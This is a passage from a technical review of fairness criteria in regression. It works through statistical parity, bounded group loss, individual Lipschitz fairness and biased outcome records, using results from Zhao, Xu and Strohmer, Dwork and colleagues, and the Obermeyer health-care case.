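Zhao tested a training method for parity on another version of the Law School data. It had 1,823 students, with undergraduate grade average as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. The baseline was a small neural network. In the other runs, a second network estimated the W₁ distance between the two genders' internal representations, and training added this distance, weighted by τ, to the loss. Zhao used 80% of the students for training and ran each setting five times. The table gives the averages, with the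 reported error bars.

| Weight τ | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Gap between group errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.034 ± 0.005 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.296 ± 0.044 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 ± 0.004 | 0.067 ± 0.008 | 0.222 ± 0.037 | 0.011 ± 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.030 ± 0.000 | 0.059 ± 0.001 | 0.116 ± 0.032 | 0.011 ± 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.034 ± 0.002 | 0.067 ± 0.004 | 0.084 ± 0.073 | 0.008 ± 0.002 |
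| 10 | 0.035 ± 0.001 | 0.069 ± 0.003 | 0.048 ± 0.059 | 0.006 ± 0.000 |

As the regularisation strength τ increased to 1, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance fell from 0.296 to 0.116, while the gap between the groups' errors stayed at 0.011. Both fell when regularisation was stronger still.

*Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (2021) helps explain why statistical parity and group loss need not improve together. It bounds the gap between group errors by the distance between the groups' outcome distributions, which training can't change, plus a term for how much the model's predictions differ between groups for people with the same outcome. Statistical parity compares all of each group's predictions regardless of outcome, so a model can move closer to parity without reducing the second term.

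If the same group had the higher error in every run, the sums and gaps in the table give each group's error. The errors were about 0.035 and 0.024 at τ = 1, and about 0.038 and 0.032 at τ = 10. Both groups did worse at the higher τ, and the gap narrowed because the better-served group lost more accuracy. The model therefore moved closer to accuracy parity but further from meeting a low limit on group loss.

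Between the baseline and τ = 1, however, both groups' errors fell along with the distance from parity. This is consistent with the lower bound, which limits how low a fair model's error can go but doesn't prevent a poor model from improving. Zhao suspects that the method reduced overfitting by clipping the network's weights. The improvement may also be partly chance, because the baseline's error bars are wide.

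The smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are hard to interpret. On a test set of about 365 students, a model with exact parity and continuous predictions would have an average distance of about 0.09. At τ = 10 the average was only 0.048, with an error bar larger than the average. This may be because in some runs the network gave nearly everyone the same prediction, which would bring the distance close to zero.

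Nor does the experiment test the warning about minorities, since the groups make up 45% and 55% of the students.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All of these results assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose the records understate every outcome in group A by 2. A model that fits the records perfectly has zero recorded loss in both groups and passes at any ζ, but its true loss in group A is 4. Whether parity helps depends on how the true outcomes compare between the groups. The table assumes two groups of equal size with equally spread outcomes.

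| True outcomes | Records | True losses of A and B when the model fits the records | True losses under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| alike | 2 too low for A | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A lower by 2 | accurate | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A higher by 2 | 2 too low for A | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

Recorded outcomes differ by 2 in both of the top rows, so the data can't show which row applies. If the true outcomes are alike, bounded group loss is misleading and parity removes part of the error. If the records are accurate, parity adds error. In the bottom row, a real difference is missing from the records, and the model passes both tests even though its predictions are wrong for group A.

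When the records are biased, tightening ζ raises the lowest true loss possible for A. By the triangle inequality, if A's recorded loss is at most ζ, its true root mean squared error is at least 2 − √ζ. Lowering ζ from 1 to 0.25 therefore raises the lowest possible true loss from 1 to at least 2.25.

Removing the protected attribute from the model does not reliably remove the bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a bias that, like this one, depends only on a person's group. In that setting, a model that perfectly estimates the biased outcome from an application inherits more of the bias when the application's features reveal more about the applicant's group.

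Biased records can also make a growing disparity appear to shrink. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". In one experiment on images of faces, when label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean ones.

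A case from American health care resembles the bottom row of the table. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial model that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. The model predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need and did not use race as an input. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

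The model looked fair when its scores were compared with recorded costs. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The average scores were also similar, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. But Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system.

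The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and 17.7% of them were Black. Parity at that cut-off would have lowered this share to 11.9%, the Black share of the whole sample. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which the Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick, the Black share of those selected rose to 46.5%. Enforcing parity would therefore have made the selection reflect patients' needs even less closely.

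Other researchers have focused on cases like the top row, where the groups' true outcomes are alike. In a lending simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the true outcome is independent of the group, and every fairness constraint that relies on the biased outcome fails. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false, because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites experiments by Wick and colleagues in which fairness and accuracy rose together when the test used simulated fair outcomes.

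These simulations assume what the fair outcomes would be, so they can't show that real outcomes follow the same pattern. Similarly, *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is always some ideal distribution of data on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate, but this doesn't mean that the true outcomes have that distribution.

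*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten fairness methods on real data about 856 school students. For each student, the dataset includes a person's guess about how the student would do and the actual result. The models were trained on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses but more accurate when tested on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The task was yes/no classification on a small dataset, and the actual results may also be biased.

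Both this study and the hospital study depended on a second, more trustworthy measure of the outcome. A developer who has such a measure can also train on a better target. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The group's share of all costs was 12.1% instead of 16.5%, so the new model was worse at finding expensive patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study the choice of features.

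Agarwal and colleagues recommend collecting more data for a group with a high loss. Without a second measure, this can backfire, because new records with the same bias as the old ones only help the model reproduce that bias more precisely.

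## When statistical parity breaks individual fairness

A model that treats similar people similarly also comes close to statistical parity if the groups are similar. Dwork and colleagues proved this for yes/no decisions in 2011. When the groups differ, the two criteria can conflict, and the most accurate way to reach parity gives different predictions to people with the same score.

### When individual fairness brings parity with it

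Suppose that each member of group a is matched with a member of group b so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the two predictions in each pair differ by at most K times the distance between the two people. Averaging over the pairs gives

W₁(predictions in a, predictions in b) ≤ K × W₁(people in a, people in b),

where the W₁ on the right is the smallest average distance d that any matching achieves. The gap between the groups' average predictions is subject to the same limit.

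This bound is the tightest possible given only K and the groups' features, because some Lipschitz model with constant K always reaches it. Dwork and colleagues show this for yes/no decisions when no distance exceeds 1, and the same result for numerical predictions follows from a standard duality theorem. For the six people with scores of 2, 4 and 6 in group A and 4, 6 and 8 in group B, W₁ is 2. The score model has K = 1 and a mean gap of 2, which equals the bound. Any model with K = 0.5 has a mean gap of at most 1.

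In the original setting, each person's prediction is a probability of being selected, so the bound applies to selection rates. The bound is much less informative when someone later turns a score into a decision, because W₁ can be tiny even when selection rates differ completely at one cut-off.

Under a Lipschitz constraint, having the groups close together is sufficient for approximate parity but not necessary. The reordering model satisfies exact parity with K = 1 although the groups are 2 apart. Moving the groups further apart does not help, however, because it increases the disparity that the constraint permits. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* is therefore wrong to give well-separated groups as a case where Lipschitz constraints can reduce group disparities.

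### Groups that are far apart

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the problem with loan advertisements. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and the distance metric, which tracks something like credit scores, splits everyone into two clusters that are far apart. The low-credit cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, which are equal numbers of people. Individual fairness requires similar treatment within each cluster but allows almost any difference between clusters. An advertiser who wants to avoid the minority can therefore show the low-credit cluster an offensive advertisement, which drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

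Parity would prevent this, but combining it with the full Lipschitz condition can make credit scores irrelevant to who sees which offer. Suppose that the whole minority is in the low-credit cluster. Parity requires minority members to see the better offer as often as the majority does overall, and the Lipschitz condition requires majority members in the same cluster to be treated like them. The remaining majority members must then see the better offer equally often too, despite their higher credit scores.

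As a compromise, Dwork and colleagues keep parity and keep the Lipschitz condition within each group, but only discourage differences across groups. They first match the minority to the majority at the lowest total distance. They then fit a model to the majority alone, adding to each person's loss the loss of whoever is matched with them. Each minority member gets the same treatment as their match.

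A version for numerical predictions and squared error can be worked out on the six people. Matching the two groups' scores by rank gives a total distance of 6. Predicting each pair's average, which minimises squared error, then gives 3, 5 and 7, as in the shift model. Matching 2 with 8, 4 with 4 and 6 with 6 also gives a total distance of 6, but it produces the reordering model, whose loss is three times as high. The total squared distance is lower for the shift model, at 12 compared with 36.

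### Why one score gets two values

Xu and Strohmer prove that this unequal treatment of equal scores is unavoidable for the most accurate parity correction. This is the barycentre correction of a model's original predictions, which replaces a prediction y in group a with

T_a(y) = Q̄(F_a(y)).

Here F_a(y) is the prediction's rank within group a, and Q̄(u) = Σ p_b × Q_b(u) is the weighted average of all the groups' predictions at rank u.

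The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The original predictions violate statistical parity.
2. The correction can take any original prediction from a member of any group, including combinations that have not yet occurred.

It also assumes, as the barycentre formula does, that predictions have a continuous distribution in each group. Xu and Strohmer's proof covers predictions of several numbers at once, but a shorter proof is enough for a single number. By the first assumption, some prediction y has a higher rank in one group, a, than in another group, b. Because the function Q̄ is strictly increasing, the corrected prediction T_a(y) is greater than T_b(y). By the second assumption, a person with prediction y would receive T_a(y) or T_b(y) depending only on their group. Two such people, one in each group, are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows their corrected predictions to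 differ by at most K × 0 = 0, which is impossible for any finite K.

Correcting only part of the way does not help. The best partial corrections, if the remaining disparity is measured with W₂, move every prediction the same share t of the way to its fair value:

(1 − t) × y + t × T_a(y).

The new predictions for two people with the same original prediction then differ by t × (T_a(y) − T_b(y)), which is smaller than before but still positive for any t above zero. On the frontier between accuracy and parity, only the original, uncorrected model satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

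### What the two assumptions exclude

Xu and Strohmer defend the first assumption by arguing that a model that already satisfies parity needs no correction. The second is reasonable for a system that will be used on new people, but the theorem depends on it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the original predictions are spread evenly from 1 to 3 in one and from 5 to 7 in the other. The correction adds 2 in the first group and subtracts 2 in the second, so both run from 3 to 5. No original prediction occurs in both groups, and the correction satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1 on the predictions that do occur. It also reverses the order of some predictions across the groups, since a 3 in the lower group becomes 5 and a 5 in the higher group becomes 3.

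The theorem applies only to the most accurate correction. A constant model and the reordering model both have parity and still satisfy individual fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* restates the proof but goes too far in concluding that parity necessarily creates inconsistencies between individuals whenever the groups differ.

The proof measures the distance between two people by the difference between their original predictions. Xu and Strohmer extend the result to distances between features, but only when the original model is group-blind, so that people with the same features start with the same prediction. A group-aware model may give such people different predictions, and the parity correction can then repair individual fairness. Suppose that a feature x has the same distribution in two equally large groups, and the original model predicts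 x − 1 in one and x + 1 in the other. The parity correction changes both predictions to x. People with equal features, whose predictions differed by 2, now get the same prediction, and the corrected model satisfies the Lipschitz condition in x with K = 1.

### Why noise does not restore the condition

Dwork and colleagues used randomised decisions, but adding random noise with mean zero to the shift model's predictions does not change the difference between the groups' expected predictions. For a score of 4, the model predicts 5 in group A and 3 in group B. If a developer adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the person in group A gets 4 or 6 and the person in group B gets 2 or 4. Their possible predictions now overlap at 4, but their expected predictions are still 5 and 3, and each group's loss has risen from 1 to 2.

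Xu and Strohmer prove two general versions of this. If the noise averages zero, the expected predictions still violate the Lipschitz condition for every K. If the noise at a given score has the same distribution in both groups, whatever its average, one person's distribution of predictions is a shifted copy of the other's. The distance between the two distributions is therefore positive under every measure, while the condition requires it to be zero.

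The proofs do not cover noise that differs between the groups and has a nonzero average. Such noise can close the gap, but only by moving the average prediction away from the barycentre, which makes it a different and less accurate correction. At the extreme, a lottery that ignores scores satisfies both statistical parity and individual fairness. Xu and Strohmer object that heavy noise is itself unfair because it makes people's qualifications irrelevant.

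### How much room the weaker version leaves

The (ε, δ) version of individual fairness, which lets predictions differ by up to δ for people within a distance of ε, can survive a parity correction. Let L be the largest change that the full correction makes to any prediction. By the bound of Xu and Strohmer already applied to the six people, the corrected predictions comply if

L ≤ (δ − ε)/2.

The correction moves each prediction by at most L, so if two people's original predictions differ by at most ε, their corrected predictions differ by at most ε + 2L. If that bound exceeds the allowed difference δ, applying only a share t of the correction is still guaranteed to keep the difference within δ, as long as t is at most (δ − ε)/(2L).

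In the six-person example, where L is 1, the full shift needs δ = 4 if ε = 2. With δ = 3, the formula guarantees only half the shift, which gives 6.5 to the person in group A with a score of 6 and 3.5 to the person in group B with a score of 4, a difference of exactly 3. Any larger shift would push this pair's difference above 3. With δ = 2, the guarantee covers only the original predictions.

The bound is exact for two equally large groups whose predictions differ only by a shift. Xu and Strohmer use such a case to show that no weaker condition on L works in general. For groups of unequal size, the bound can be larger than necessary. If group A had four times as many members as group B, the correction would add 0.4 in A and subtract 1.6 in B. L would then be 1.6, and the formula would give δ = ε + 3.2. But no two people's predictions move apart by more than 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, so δ = ε + 2 is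 enough. A developer can always replace 2L with the difference between the largest and smallest change, counting reductions as negative. For a pure shift between groups of 84% and 16%, as in the Law School data, this reduces the amount added to ε by about 40%.

The choice of partial correction also matters. Wang and colleagues derived different corrections for limits on W₁, W₂ and W∞. In the earlier example, where two equal groups differed by 1 in the lower half of the ranks and 7 in the upper half, a tolerance of 2.5 requires these changes:

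| Parity requirement | Largest change to a prediction | δ − ε that guarantees compliance |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ at most 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| W₂ at most 2.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| W∞ at most 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Exact parity | 3.5 | 7 |

All four corrections violate the strict Lipschitz condition if they must accept any score from either group. W∞ leaves scores in the lower half unchanged, but it moves scores in the upper half further than the other two partial corrections do.

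### A correction to the frontier formula

To apply the result, a developer has to convert a tolerance for disparity into a share t. Xu and Strohmer measure disparity by drawing two people's groups at random, taking the squared W₂ distance between those groups' predictions, averaging over all draws and taking the square root. For a tolerance d, they give

t = 1 − d/(√2 × V).

They define V as the smallest average squared change that achieves parity. The units in the formula then do not match, because d is in the units of the prediction and V is in squared units. V has to be the square root of that minimum.

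The error doesn't show in the six-person example because the squared loss there is 1 and so is its root. It shows when every score is doubled. The groups are then 4 apart and every prediction moves by 2, so the squared loss is 4 and its root is 2. Two random draws come from different groups half the time, so the original disparity is √(½ × 16) = 2.83. At a tolerance of 2.83 the original predictions already comply, so t should be zero. The formula gives zero when V is the root, 2, but an unnecessary correction of one half when V is the squared loss, 4. The squared quantity comes from an earlier paper by the same authors, *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022), where it is the mean squared error that parity adds.

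The values reported in the experiments appear to be square roots of the squared loss. For a linear model of *Communities and Crime*, Xu and Strohmer report V = 0.146. If this were the squared loss itself, the two groups' predictions would have to be at least 0.76 apart in W₂, even though crime rates are on a scale from 0 to 1 and average 0.24.

### Law School and Communities and Crime

Xu and Strohmer applied their guarantee to two datasets. The first covers 20,454 law students, with grade average as the target and race (white or non-white) as the protected attribute. The second is the crime data, whose 1,994 communities they grouped by whether more than 30% of residents were Black, a different split from those used elsewhere. On each dataset they trained a linear regression and a small neural network, then approximated the barycentre correction with a simpler one that only shifts and stretches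 each group's predictions.

| Data and model | V, the typical change | L, the largest change | δ − ε for 30% of the correction | δ − ε for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, linear | 0.074 | 0.959 | 0.58 | 1.92 |
| Law School, network | 0.084 | 1.265 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Communities and Crime, linear | 0.146 | 1.045 | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| Communities and Crime, network | 0.150 | 1.385 | 0.83 | 2.77 |

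The last two columns follow from L by the formula. (One figure caption gives 1.250 instead of 1.265 for the Law School network, which makes little difference.) Xu and Strohmer highlighted the parts of the frontier guaranteed when δ − ε is 30%, 60% and 90% of 2L, which are the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the correction. They chose the tolerances as shares of 2L, so the percentages illustrate the theorem rather than test it.

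The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. On the crime data, when only 30% of the linear model's correction is applied, the guarantee still allows two communities with identical original predictions to end up 0.63 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. For the full correction, it allows a gap of 2.09, which does not constrain predictions that stay between 0 and 1.

Much of this looseness comes from L. It is 7 to 15 times the typical change because it describes the worst case, which Xu and Strohmer did not measure directly. They multiplied the largest proportional stretch by the largest prediction in the sample, then added the largest shift in a group's average, so L may be larger than the change for any actual person. A developer who has the corrected predictions could compute the largest change among real people, or count the pairs that violate the chosen tolerance, and would probably find that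 more of the frontier is acceptable.

The original model also contributes to the gap between predictions for similar people. If it is Lipschitz in the features with constant K, its predictions for people within a distance of ε differ by at most Kε, and the full correction can raise this difference to as much as Kε + 2L. The linear Law School model had K = 0.1265, so the upper bound after 30% of the correction was 0.1265ε + 0.58. For students who are close together, nearly all of this bound comes from the parity correction.

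### Rank within a group or position in the population

Xu and Strohmer trace the conflict to two ideas of similarity, which they call relative and absolute. The barycentre correction uses relative similarity, so it treats people alike if they hold the same rank within their own groups. Individual fairness usually uses absolute similarity, so it treats people alike if they hold the same position in the whole population.

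In one example, a college predicts students' grades from a standardised test and wants parity between men and women. If the median man has a predicted grade of 3.0 and the median woman 3.4, and the groups are equally large, the correction gives both 3.2. These two students are alike by relative similarity, but by absolute similarity the median man is like a woman whose original prediction was also 3.0. She ranks below the median woman, so her corrected prediction is below 3.2 and therefore lower than his.

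Under a distance based on relative similarity, the correction can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If we add 1 to the scores of the people in group A and subtract 1 from those in group B before measuring distance between the same six people, the shift model has K = 1, because its predictions equal the adjusted scores. Dwork and colleagues suggested a general version, which searches for the distance closest to the original under which the groups are close together. They describe it as consistent with one rationale for affirmative action, that unequal access to resources leaves some people's potential undeveloped, so one of the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should count as similar to one of the strongest members of the other group.

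### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that statistical parity and individual fairness need not express different principles. Treating like cases alike requires deciding which differences between people count, and that decision can take account of injustice between groups. On this view, supporters of the two criteria disagree about what caused the group difference.

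Binns considers a college whose applicants from group A have lower scores on the SAT, an admissions test. If the college concludes that disadvantage lowers their scores by 100 points on average, it can treat an applicant from group A with 1,500 as similar to one from group B with 1,600. The same belief could justify statistical parity. If the college instead concludes that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare unadjusted scores. The corresponding group criterion is then equal calibration, which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable in every group but allows average predictions to differ.

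| Belief about the group difference | Distance between individuals | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | unadjusted | equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | adjusted for group | statistical parity |

Combining a distance from one row with a group criterion from the other creates a conflict. Xu and Strohmer's theorem covers one such combination, statistical parity with an unadjusted distance.

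In a second example, a bank finds that its clerks were more lenient about men's late repayments, which made men's records look better than women's. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse record may complain of unequal treatment. Binns accepts that this can happen under both the adjusted distance and parity. The bank answers that the two records were never comparable, and the man can reject that answer only by disputing the bank's account of how the records arose.

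*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements available. A college might want to know an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Under one worldview, "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect the qualities almost faithfully. Under the other, "we're all equal", the groups have similar abilities and measured differences come from bias. Because nobody observes the underlying qualities, the measurements alone cannot show which worldview is right.

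*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* later gave the argument a causal form. It describes a fictitious world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. Outcomes there are independent of the group, so an accurate model satisfies statistical parity, and people with equal features in that world get equal predictions. The paper approximates this world by transforming the data before training, and tests two methods for doing so on simulated data and US mortgage applications. Group criteria and accuracy are then largely compatible. But accuracy here is measured on the transformed data, and the transformation depends on an assumed causal model. Similarity is also measured in the fictitious world, so two applicants with identical real records can get different predictions.

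In these arguments, the conflict disappears completely only if the adjustment accounts for the whole difference between the groups. Binns discusses the two ends of a spectrum, and many real cases may lie between them. Suppose that the test understates every score in group A by 1, while the groups' averages differ by 2. After the adjustment, group A has scores of 3, 5 and 7, and group B still has 4, 6 and 8. The shift model, which satisfies parity, now leaves group A's adjusted scores unchanged and subtracts 1 from group B's. A person with an adjusted score of 5 would get a prediction of 5 in group A and 4 in group B. This gap is half as large as before, but no finite K allows it.

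An adjustment can also be right on average and wrong for individuals. Suppose the test understates scores by 4 points for the half of group A who took it in a second language and is accurate for the other half. Adding 2 points to everyone in group A corrects the group's average but leaves equally able members 4 points apart. Parity between groups A and B would not reveal this gap. In a related result, Friedler and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee similar decisions for truly similar people unless measurements are assumed to be nearly faithful.

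Some people want parity for reasons unrelated to biased records. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, conclude that group fairness may unavoidably harm individual fairness, and that whether to accept this depends on the quality of the data and the aims of the policy. One aim they mention is a more balanced distribution of education and jobs. A college that pursues this aim and believes its test scores are accurate has to justify giving different predictions to applicants it considers equally qualified, because it cannot claim that the distance needs adjusting.

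## What individual fairness and bounded group loss say about each other

Bounded group loss limits prediction errors, while individual fairness limits differences between predictions. Neither criterion implies the other, and sometimes a model can meet one only by violating the other.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A model that predicts the same number for everyone satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 0, but its group losses can be arbitrarily high. If it predicts 100 for the six people with outcomes from 2 to 8, both groups have a loss above 8,800.

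Models with the same K can also have very different errors on the same group. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives a regression example in which a minority has x between −1 and 0, the majority has x between 0 and 1, and the average outcome at x is |x|. Only the majority's outcomes are noisy. The line through the origin with the lowest average absolute error overall predicts x, so K is 1 and the minority's average absolute error is 1. Predicting |x| instead would keep K at 1 and reduce the minority's error to zero.

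Conversely, a group's loss can be low even when the model makes a very large error for one member. Suppose a model predicts 99 of a group's 100 members exactly and is wrong by 10 for the last one. That person's squared error is 100, but the group's loss is only 1, so the group meets ζ = 1. If someone with the same outcome and an accurate prediction is at a distance of 0.1 from that person, the model satisfies individual fairness only if K is at least 100. In general, a limit of ζ on a group of n people allows a single error as large as √(nζ), so the same limit protects each member less in a larger group.

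Separate models for each group can reduce every group's loss while treating people with the same features differently. In an example from *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups, but the outcome is always 0 in one group and always 1 in the other. A group-aware model makes no errors, but its predictions for two people with the same x can differ by 1. If the distance ignores group membership, these two people are at distance 0, so the model violates individual fairness for every finite K. If the model has to give them equal predictions, at least one group's loss is 0.25 or more, as in the earlier one-constant example.

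### A conflict inside one group

Suppose group A has two people, with x = 0 and 1 and outcomes of 0 and 1. Group B also has two people, with x = 5 and 6 and outcomes of 3 and 7. The distance between two people is the difference in x.

With K = 1, B's predictions can differ by at most 1, but the outcomes differ by 4, so the two errors must add up to at least 3. The average of their squares is smallest when each error is 1.5, so B's loss cannot fall below 1.5² = 2.25. Predictions of 4.5 and 5.5 achieve this. Group A can still have exact predictions, because the rise from 1 at x = 1 to 4.5 at x = 5 is within the limit of 4.

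For K between 1 and 4, B's lowest possible loss is ((4 − K)/2)², and the same model can predict A's outcomes exactly:

| K | Loss of A | Lowest loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

This conflict arises because B's outcomes change faster with x than K allows, so it would exist even if B were the only group. If a developer chose K = 1 because it suited group A, the constraint would increase prediction error only for B.

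But with only two people in B, the steep rise from 3 to 7 could be due to chance. Suppose the average outcomes at x = 5 and x = 6 are really 4.5 and 5.5, with a noise variance of 2.25. On new people, the model with K = 1 has a loss of 2.25, all of it noise, while the model that predicts 3 and 7 has a loss of 4.5. Here the Lipschitz condition reduces B's loss by preventing overfitting. Individual fairness and bounded group loss also don't conflict if the average outcome for given features is the same in both groups and changes no faster than K allows, because the most accurate model is then individually fair.

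### From similar predictions to similar errors

Zhao proves a positive link between individual fairness and accuracy parity. If a group-blind model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant K, then

|mean absolute error of a − mean absolute error of b| ≤ √(K² + 1) × W₁(a, b).

Here W₁ compares the groups' joint distributions of features and outcomes. The distance between a person with features x and outcome y and another with x′ and y′ is √(d(x, x′)² + (y − y′)²). Zhao uses a duality theorem, but matching people across the groups gives the same result:

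1. Match the members of the two groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This average is W₁.
2. By the triangle inequality, the absolute errors of two matched people differ by at most |f(x) − f(x′)| + |y − y′|.
3. By the Lipschitz condition, this is at most K·d(x, x′) + |y − y′|.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(K² + 1) times the distance between the two people.
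5. The difference between the groups' average errors is at most the average difference within pairs, which gives the bound.

The same argument with W₂ in place of W₁ limits the difference between the groups' root mean squared errors.

The bound limits the difference between the groups' errors but not how large those errors are, because each step compares one person's error with another's. Adding 100 to every prediction of the six-person score model leaves K at 1 and gives both groups a mean absolute error of 100. Similarly, *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* shows that any constant prediction, however inaccurate, gives two groups equal losses if their outcomes have the same mean and the same mean square.

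When the groups are far apart, the bound is too loose to be useful. In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1 in group A and 3 and 7 in group B, W₁ is about 6.8. With K = 1, the bound is 9.6, which is more than the range of outcomes, but the best model's mean absolute errors for the two groups differ by only 1.5. With K = 4, the bound rises to 28, although a model can then predict everyone exactly.

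For groups that differ, Zhao suggests transforming the features to bring the groups closer. This can reduce W₁ only so much, because W₁ also includes the distance between the groups' outcomes, which this doesn't change. If the outcomes differ, Zhao's lower bound on error under parity also limits how accurate the predictions can be when they are made alike across groups.

The bound also depends on the units of the features. Suppose that matched students are 10 LSAT points and 0.2 grade points apart, and K is 0.02 per LSAT point. The formula allows the groups' errors to differ by about 10 grade points. If we measure LSAT scores in units of 50 points, K becomes 1 and the bound falls to 0.4. The bound at step 3 is 0.4 in either case, so it is safer to use.

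An auditor who knows the outcomes can compute both groups' errors directly. The bound is mainly useful before training, because it applies to every model with a given K.

### Loss limits for many subgroups

A loss limit protects individuals better if it also applies to smaller groups within each group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, place this approach between group and individual fairness. They study multi-group learning, which seeks one model f that satisfies

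loss of f on g ≤ lowest loss on g of any model in a chosen class + ε

for every group g in a large collection. This limits regret rather than loss, so a group's loss can still be high. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can give each one its own best model. If they do, a young woman belongs to the groups "young" and "women", and their best models may give her different predictions.

When loss is squared error and groups are defined by features, predicting the conditional mean outcome minimises every group's loss at once, so that goal is always achievable in principle. Rothblum and Yona contrast this with requiring parity across many groups, which may be possible only with trivial predictions or by deliberately making predictions worse for some people.

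Their paper covers yes/no outcomes. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, allow any loss between 0 and 1, which includes squared error if outcomes and predictions lie in that range. For finite collections of models and groups, one of their algorithms guarantees, with high probability, an excess loss on group g of at most a constant times

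√(log(number of models × number of groups) / n_g),

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group. With a million models, going from a thousand groups to a million raises this limit by only about 15%. Shrinking a group from 10,000 examples to 100 makes it ten times as large. Very small groups therefore get little protection.

Tosh and Hsu also offer a simpler method that produces a list of rules, such as "if the applicant is under 25, use model 1; otherwise use model 2". Its guarantee is weaker, and its predictions can jump at the edge of a group, so two almost identical applicants just under and just over 25 may get very different predictions. Adding groups can therefore reduce subgroup losses while making individual fairness worse.

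The latest results on data requirements cover only yes/no classifiers. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) limits the excess loss to ε in every group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(γ²ε²), or 1/(γε²) if each person belongs to a limited number of groups that the algorithm can list. When γ is 1%, 1/γ² is 10,000 and 1/γ is 100.

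### Calibration within subgroups

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, study squared error directly. A model is multicalibrated if, among the members of each chosen group who receive a prediction of v, the average outcome is v. Two earlier papers, by Kim and colleagues and by Gopalan and colleagues, had extended this definition from groups to general classes of functions. For classes that allow rescaling and shifting, Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that a model is multicalibrated exactly when, among all people who receive a prediction of v, no model in the class has a lower squared error than predicting v. If the class includes models that are constant outside a particular group, the comparison also holds within that group.

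Their algorithm divides people by their current predictions, fits a new regression to each set, rounds the results to a grid and repeats until the error stops falling. Its predictions approach the conditional mean if the regression class can predict better than a constant on any set of people whose average outcomes vary with their features. Every group defined by features then has almost the lowest loss those features allow.

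To guarantee this, the groups have to capture differences in outcomes, and having many groups is not enough. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that predicting the population mean for everyone is approximately multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly chosen groups.

### Loss limits for each person

If the groups become so small that each contains only people with identical features, a loss limit does restrict differences between predictions. Let m(x) be the average outcome for people with features x, and suppose that the expected squared error is at most ζ at every x. Each prediction is then within √ζ of m(x), so

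|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |m(x) − m(x′)| + 2√ζ.

If m satisfies the Lipschitz condition, f satisfies it with an added allowance of 2√ζ, which is 0.1 when ζ = 0.0025. Most outcomes are too noisy to meet such a low limit, but the same result holds with a limit on each person's regret in place of ζ.

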